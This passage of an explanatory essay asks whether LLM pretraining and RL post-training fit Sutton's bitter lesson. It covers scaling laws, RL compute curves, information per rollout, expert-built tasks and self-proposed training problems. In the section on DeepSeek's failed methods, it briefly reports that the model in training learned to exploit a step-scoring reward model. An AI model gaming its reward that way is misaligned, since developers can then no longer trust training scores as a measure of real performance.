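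The language models' weights stayed fixed during these searches. Results got worse when DeepMind removed the evolutionary part, so that the system no longer built on its earlier programs, and also when the system used only a small language model. Both the search and the quality of the model mattered. Yue and colleagues name AlphaEvolve as a possible way past the limits they found in RLVR.

These tests don't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The Gemini models had been through both, and the published tests did not include the same search with a Gemini base model. Post-training may have helped a great deal, for example by making the models better at editing code, or a base model might have found the same algorithm with more attempts. People also chose problems where a program could score every candidate, and they wrote the scoring programs. AlphaEvolve shows that a language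 model can generate variations that lead to a real discovery, but it doesn't show how much RL contributed.

### OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents new results on a much larger scale. The company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

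The Lean proofs are the easiest to trust, but mathematicians still have to check that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new and interesting. For the other manuscripts, they also have to check the arguments.

Even if every proof is correct, readers can't tell from the manuscripts which stage of training was responsible. Finding out would require testing the model before and after RL on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and the same checking. Outsiders can't run that test while OpenAI keeps the model private.

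## How each stage improves with more computation

The first of the two tests in Sutton's 2019 lesson is whether a method keeps improving as computation grows. Researchers have measured this for much longer in pretraining than in reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on pretraining. If the model is a suitable size and there is enough text, the loss $L$ follows a power law in the computation $C$:

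$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, wherever the developer starts. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times as much computation, or about a million times. The returns are small but predictable, so a laboratory can use cheap runs to estimate what an expensive one will achieve.

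Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the text should instead grow at the same pace. Their law has separate terms for the number of weights, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is loss that no model could remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would reach 1.85.

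Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that both teams fitted their laws to existing results without checking the predictions at larger scales. DeepSeek checked its own laws against larger runs in 2024.

### The supply of human text

A pretraining run takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. If both grow at the same pace, a run with 100 times the computation needs ten times as much text. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on up to 33 trillion tokens, so a run with 100 times as much computation would need about 330 trillion. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. They expected developers to be training on all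 of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can get more out of the text they have. A 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff found that up to four passes through the same text work nearly as well as new text. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford used extra computation in place of extra text by strengthening regularisation, repeating passes and combining several models. They estimated that their baseline recipe would need about five times as much text to do as well. Their training set had only 200 million tokens, though, so the saving may differ for commercial models.

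In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. He sees little progress in scaling it since. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5 and soon retired that model.

Pretraining therefore passes the first test until the text runs out. Sutton had this kind of limit in mind when he objected to scaling with human input.

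### The S-shaped curve in reinforcement learning

RL had no comparable law for language models until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which reported experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one training chip). They did most of the work at Meta, with a model of 8 billion weights and about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each.

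The share of correct attempts, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches as computation grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that brings half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61%, and gets half of its gain from the first 2,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 2$:

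| GPU-hours | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 54% |
| 8,000 | 59% |
| 16,000 | 60% |
| 32,000 | 61% |

The first doubling adds 11 percentage points and the last adds less than one.

In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores stayed close to the prediction. The same approach worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, with a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

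They also tested which design choices raise the ceiling and which mainly change how fast a model approaches it.

| Design choice | Effect when first tested |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| CISPO or GSPO, two newer RL losses, instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
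| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating new attempts continuously while the weights update | Mainly faster |
| Different ways of normalising advantages | Little difference |
| More attempts per problem but fewer problems per batch | Little difference |

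The arithmetic matters because one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and small rounding differences between them distort the update.

The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than the table suggests. The abstract lists the choice of training problems among the factors that mainly affect speed, but dropping easy problems raised the ceiling in the team's own test. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most of these versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Going back to the DAPO loss, for instance, mainly made training slower. A single choice can matter much less in a good recipe than in a poor one.

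### What a ceiling would mean for the lesson

If a fixed ceiling applied to all RL on language models, post-training would fail the first test, because it would improve quickly and then level off like the hand-built methods in Sutton's histories. ScaleRL's ceiling of about 61% is well short of a perfect score, so the model doesn't level off simply because it has run out of problems to solve.

However, the formula describes one model trained on one set of problems. Larger models, longer attempts and larger batches all use more computation, and they all raised the ceiling. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL computation. A developer who reaches the ceiling with one model can therefore use more computation to train a bigger one.

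People devised the better loss and the more precise arithmetic, but neither contains any knowledge of mathematics. They are closer to the "fancy algorithms" that Sutton accepts than to handwritten chess rules about pawn structure. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better on a small compute budget do worse on a large one, and they present this as an instance of the bitter lesson.

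The training problems are harder to reconcile with the lesson. In these experiments, more computation meant more passes through the same 53,000 problems. If the ceiling partly reflects how much a model can learn from that set, raising the ceiling may require new problems, whose supply depends partly on people.

### What the 2026 results add

A ceiling is hard to measure before a model gets close to it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone in one run and on mathematics and programming in another. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates almost equally well.

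They then continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the computation. The mathematics run stayed close to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both formulas can approximate the same training process over a limited range, so a good fit to either is weak evidence about what happens much later. They report that Meta found log-linear gains in training scores for Muse Spark, its 2026 model. If those scores are percentages, the trend must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

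Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided that problem by using Elo ratings, which have no maximum. They trained agents from scratch in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and rated them by comparing their scores on the same levels. Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computation, and the fitted laws predicted results with up to 100 times more computation. The average game score was much less predictable. The best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with computation, and the team argues against expecting such laws in every RL environment. Because the agents learned without human examples but were not language models, the results support Sutton's general claim about RL better than any claim about post-training.

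The results of RL also depend on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and applied RL to chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL, and the team saw the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematical text.

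Shen and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. When they measured success on the first attempt, the best share for RL in a model with 20 million weights rose from 5% on small budgets to 32% on large ones. This supports the idea that RL can use growing computation. But when the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, extra RL barely helped the larger ones, and more pretraining often helped more. This fits the earlier evidence that standard RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable.

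*Scaling* can thus refer to several kinds of improvement. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a better benchmark score may come from a higher performance ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in how researchers measure success.

### How much information a rollout carries

Pretraining gives the model a target at every token, whereas in RLVR a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive a reward based only on whether the final answer was right.

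Information theory makes the difference measurable. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so the word "Paris" carries 4.3 bits for a model that gave it a probability of 0.05, and 0.7 bits for one that gave it 0.6. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that text provides about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining. A right-or-wrong reward provides on average

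$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt, where $p$ is now the chance of success. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time.

When a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 25% of the time, each reward carries 0.81 bits of information, so the eight rewards provide at most 6.5 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the same amount of pretraining text would provide about 240,000 bits, or 37,000 times as much. That ratio would be about ten times larger if the model solved the problem only 1% of the time. Ord calculates that for agents that write a million tokens per task, RL provides on the order of a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

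He cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measures of what it does learn, and that rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit. Some information is also more valuable, since whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that RL makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but improves them less broadly than pretraining did.

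*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with succeeding at a particular task, whereas the reward is entirely about success. A few bits of reward information can therefore change performance quickly, provided pretraining has already brought the model close to succeeding. This would explain why RL can bring large gains within a few hundred updates.

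The essay's main evidence is that training a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though the supervised loss covers every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt passed the check. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits regardless of its length, and the model needs about 100 attempts to find one. Both methods therefore get similarly little information, so the comparison doesn't show that a few well-targeted bits are more useful than many poorly targeted ones.

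The essay also restates the bitter lesson in statistical terms, as the claim that more computation can overcome random noise in a training signal but not systematic error. By this reasoning, RL with an accurate checker should scale well despite its noise. But the essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, so the argument doesn't extend to flawed reward models.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's other argument uses benchmark results instead of information theory. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more computation at run time raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 shows roughly the same rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88%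 as RL training increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computation. Other researchers had estimated that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more computation at run time. RL seems to need twice as many factors of ten as run-time computation for the same improvement, so Ord estimates that matching one step would take a millionfold increase in RL computation.

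RL was still good value at first because developers used so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, using ten times as much multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought one or two more jumps in reasoning were possible before RL became too expensive to scale much further.

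In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI agreed that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer responses, but found the data too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts, and each chart has only a few points.

Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the score rises more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO. If OpenAI achieved a similar improvement, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much RL computation instead of 10,000 times. This is only an illustration, because the ScaleRL experiments used much less computation than o1 and o3, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the slope.

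Epoch AI's other answer is about the cost of running models that write long responses. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Lower prices for existing abilities don't show that further RL will produce new ones.

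The information argument doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope that Ord found. On a logarithmic chart, a method that is always 10,000 times less efficient has the same slope but starts further to the right. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency falls as training continues, which could happen if attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times as much computation allows only ten times as many updates.

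Ord's estimate is best read as a warning about the methods of 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a good deal since then, but testing his forecast would require knowing how much RL computation was used to train them.

### How much computation developers spend on post-training

DeepSeek has disclosed the most about how much computation its post-training uses. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained without SFT, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek said that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining.

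OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that RL was by then using about as much computation as pretraining. Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that point by November.

These shares are not strictly comparable. Chips generate new text less efficiently than they process existing text, because during generation they spend much of the time moving data in and out of memory. RL therefore takes up a larger share of GPU-hours than of arithmetic operations. The token counts in the 2026 reports on GLM-5, Instella-MoE and DeepSeek-V4 don't provide a comparable figure either, since they cover the text used before RL, while the computation RL uses depends on the number and length of the model's attempts.

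For most closed models released in 2026, no figure for post-training's share of computation is public.

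## How much human knowledge goes into post-training

The second test in Sutton's 2019 essay is whether an approach works without built-in human knowledge. People put their knowledge into post-training as answers, goals and methods. An answer is a demonstration for the model to copy. A goal defines what counts as success, such as passing a test suite. A method prescribes how to achieve the goal, as a chess programmer's rules about pawn structure did.

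The essay argues against building in methods, but it is hard to read as an argument against building in goals, because people chose the goal of every system it praises. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, which determine who wins, and left the program to learn how to win. In 2026 Sutton appealed to scientists to share their goals with AI, which would make little sense if doing so went against the lesson. His position on building in answers is less simple. He accepts prior knowledge as a starting point but objects when a system needs more of it for every improvement.

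The same objection can apply to goals. Winning at Go is a single goal, and it never becomes too easy in self-play because the opponent improves too. But a programming task stops being useful once a model nearly always solves it. If people have to write every replacement, more training requires more human work, even though nobody shows the model a solution. A goal can also build in a method, as when a rubric gives points for using induction and so rewards its writer's idea of how to prove the theorem.

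A fair comparison of pretraining and post-training must therefore include how much new human work each further improvement needs, as well as how much knowledge people have already put in.

### Hand-designed strategies in programming contests

OpenAI compared a hand-designed method with further training in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its o1-ioi system was a version of o1 with extra RL on programming problems. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's researchers added a strategy for choosing which programs to submit:

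1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and sample 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write code that generates 256 random test inputs, and more code that checks whether those inputs are valid.
3. Group together the programs that give identical outputs on all the inputs.
4. Score the programs using a learned scoring function, the public tests and their errors on the generated inputs, then rank the groups by average score. The researchers tuned the penalties on earlier contests.
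5. Submit up to 50 programs, rotating among the subtasks and starting with the hardest.

The later o3 model had more RL training and no such strategy. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

| System | How OpenAI chose programs | Submissions per problem | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
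| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's o1-ioi used a strategy written by people to choose which of its programs to submit. The strategy gained it 57 points under the contest's submission limit. On the same problems, o3 later scored 183 points more than o1-ioi without using the strategy, which put it above the gold medal threshold of about 360 points.

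Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, followed the same pattern. Extra RL raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the selection strategy raised it further to 2,214. Most of the strategy's gain came from one simple rule, which rejected any program that failed the public tests. The o3 model reached 2,724.

This resembles Sutton's histories, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and a more heavily trained system then overtakes it. But o3 may also have drawn on human methods. It often wrote a slow, simple program to check the outputs of its fast one. Competitive programmers have long done the same, so o3 could have learned the idea in pretraining and come to use it more often through RL.

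OpenAI ran o3 on the IOI problems after the contest but published no score for o3 with o1-ioi's strategy added. Other teams have since combined RL-trained models with strategies of this kind. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by grouping programs by behaviour, ranking them and rotating submissions, much as o1-ioi did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes generating 40 new programs per round for up to 50 rounds per subtask, with the judge's earlier verdicts in the prompt. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another iterative strategy, GenCorrect, used after SFT and RL.

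Hand-designed strategies therefore did not disappear after o3. Most of them organise a search, though, which is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The parts that depend on the IOI's scoring rules are closer to the human knowledge he warns against building in.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without demonstrations

DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model explored, so it trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

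However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages: SFT on thousands of demonstrations, RL, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and more RL.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
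| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

After the first demonstrations, R1 was 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME and 30 behind on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples. The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, but R1-Zero still scored higher on CNMO and GPQA. Demonstrations were therefore not necessary for strong results on questions with checkable answers. They also don't explain all of R1's other gains, because its last RL stage alone raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6.

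Most of the demonstrations also began as model output. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model used those as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. Of the 800,000 later examples, about 600,000 were the model's own reasoning after filtering. People mainly supplied a style here, and rewarding the model for keeping to one language, as people preferred, slightly lowered its performance.

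R1-Zero still depended heavily on human knowledge. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found many answers from OpenAI's models on the web pages it had collected. To test whether reasoning copied from those models explained R1-Zero's results, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

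People also supplied most of the goals. DeepSeek's reasoning data for RL included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions and 17,000 programming problems. The team concluded that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation.

### Step-by-step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek also reported two methods that failed. One was a reward model that scored each step of a solution. The team found it difficult to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and human labelling would not scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model. In the earlier DeepSeekMath experiments, scoring steps had worked better than scoring only the result. The extra guidance helped in the smaller experiment but wasn't worth using in the larger one, which fits Sutton's pattern, though the two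 projects also differed in other ways.

The second failure supports Sutton less clearly, because the method that failed was a form of search. DeepSeek divided answers into parts and used a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, to guide a tree search like AlphaGo's. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at every position. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could branch, but this sometimes left the model stuck with mediocre answers. DeepSeek also struggled to train an accurate value model.

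A general method can therefore fail when developers carry it over from a game with well-defined moves. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not rule out either approach. AlphaProof uses tree search successfully, with a proof checker to determine which steps are valid.

### Paying experts to write tasks

By 2025, AI developers were paying people to build RL environments for office work and software development. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a request to reconcile some invoices, and a script that checks the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI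 developers, said that month that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day. People in the industry told Epoch AI in early 2026 that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each.

Patel had defended language models against Sutton, but in a December 2025 essay he treated this industry as evidence of a weakness in them. If models could soon learn on the job as people do, he argued, developers would not need to train them in advance on every piece of office software. On this view, expert-built environments are another way of putting human knowledge into models.

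The objection that post-training relies on human knowledge is strongest where experts supply answers. A banker's finished financial model gives the language model a demonstration, and a detailed rubric can prescribe a method. A script that only checks whether the accounts balance sets a goal, and the language model still has to work out how to meet it.

More computation can also get more training out of each task. At $1,000 each, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million. Sampling 100 attempts at each task gives a million rollouts, and sampling 1,000 gives ten million without any more work from the experts. But the returns shrink as the model masters the tasks, and teaching it another profession may require buying another set. If skills carried over well from one kind of task to another, so that practice at accounting also improved legal work, the cost of experts would grow much more slowly than the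 range of things a model can do.

### If the engineers went on holiday

Javed asked who would generate synthetic data if the engineers at the large laboratories went on holiday, and the same question applies to RL environments. His example for Sequoia Capital was a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. A company would need experts who understood the problem before it could make useful synthetic data for the drone, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them.

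Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that developers can use a loss curve to tell which of two datasets works better. She also pointed to self-driving companies that train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers build those simulators, compare them with real roads and correct the errors. He doesn't object to simulation, but thinks a system should learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when it is wrong.

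Developers can already hand parts of this work to models. For 7,655 problems from two programming websites, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek threw out any case that a known correct solution failed, then selected those that exposed mistakes in incorrect solutions. The tests were reliable because DeepSeek could check them against correct and incorrect programs that contestants had already submitted.

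### Models that write their own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove all human-written tasks from RLVR. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model both to propose problems and to solve them. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The system runs the code in Python to check both the problem and the answer.

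The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar{r}$ is the solver's average success rate, the reward for a valid problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a problem the solver gets right once, 0.125 for one it gets right seven times, and nothing for one it always or never gets right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that both limits matter because a proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures drifts towards unsolvable noise, and one rewarded only for successes writes trivial problems.

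On a combined average for mathematics and programming, the system scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-selected problems without demonstrations. Its gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. The system practised only on code, yet two 7-billion-weight versions gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained by ordinary RLVR on expert-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65. This is encouraging evidence that skills can carry over between subjects. But the main results came from Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues had found that some of these could improve in mathematics even with random rewards, so part of the gain may come from bringing out habits the models already had.

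"Zero data" refers only to the RL stage. Zhao and colleagues started from models already trained on human text and code. They also chose the three kinds of problem, the reward formula and the programming language. According to *SPADE* (2026), the system's only seed was the identity function, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Researchers have since extended the idea to other tasks. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains one copy of a model to write tasks that require software tools and another copy to solve those tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) turns Huang's suggestion about loss curves into a training signal. It favours generated problems that would move the weights in a similar direction to a fixed set of reference problems if the model trained on them. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has a model write tasks for agents and the checks for those tasks.

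| System | What the model generates | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Programs and inputs | A base model, Python, three kinds of problem and the reward rule |
| *Tool-R0* | Tasks that use software tools | A base model, descriptions of the domains and a filtering procedure |
| *CompassPlay* | Programming problems | A pretrained model and an external set of solved problems |
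| *Explorer-Zero* | Tasks for agents, with checks | A pretrained model and a working environment |

*Explorer-Zero* offers the most direct comparison between self-generated and human-written tasks. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent with 30 billion weights completed 59.67% of the test tasks after training on tasks it generated itself, compared with 62.65% after RL on human-annotated tasks. The human tasks had a larger lead elsewhere, but training on self-generated tasks was also useful preparation for training on human ones.

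These results weaken Javed's objection but do not remove it. Without further work from engineers, the proposer could keep writing tasks for AppWorld, but it could not build an environment for a profession that nobody had simulated. The proposer also learned what counts as a sensible task from human text.

David Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence wants to remove that dependence too, by building what it calls a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience instead of from human data. This is much more ambitious than self-play with a base model. Someone or something would still have to provide environments where the system's first attempts could earn some reward.

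### The human choices in pretraining data

Engineers also decide what data a model is pretrained on. In 2019, Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google cleaned a large collection of web pages with handwritten rules. For instance, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped any page with a curly bracket in order to exclude code. For Llama 3, Meta chose a mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages.

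Learned filters have since replaced some of the rules. In 2024, researchers at Hugging Face had a language model grade nearly half a million web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on the grades. The classifier cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on a sample of the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Replacing rules with a classifier is a small example of the bitter lesson, but a person still wrote the grading instructions that defined "educational".

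The same three categories show how differently the stages use people.

| What people supply | Pretraining | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Trillions of tokens of human writing | Few or none, apart from answer keys |
| Goals | One loss for all text | Thousands of tasks, each with a check |
| Methods | Rules for filtering and mixing text | Output formats and sometimes scores for individual steps |

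Pretraining uses far more human knowledge than RLVR, almost all of it in the form of answers. But most of the text already existed before developers used it, so a larger run needs little new human effort until the text runs out. RLVR developers have to commission new tasks as the old ones become too easy. Brooks's complaint about uncounted human ingenuity therefore applies to both stages, and the lesson's objection to scaling with human input could become more pressing for RLVR if models can't take over writing the tasks.

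Pretraining could also stop depending on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) replaces it with the output of generated computer programs. One model, the learner, trains on these sequences with the ordinary next-token loss. RL rewards a second model, the generator, for producing sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. Cowsik and Dolev then test the learner on natural data that neither model has seen. They call the work an initial proof of concept. If the method scaled to useful language models, pretraining would rely on people less than today's RLVR does.
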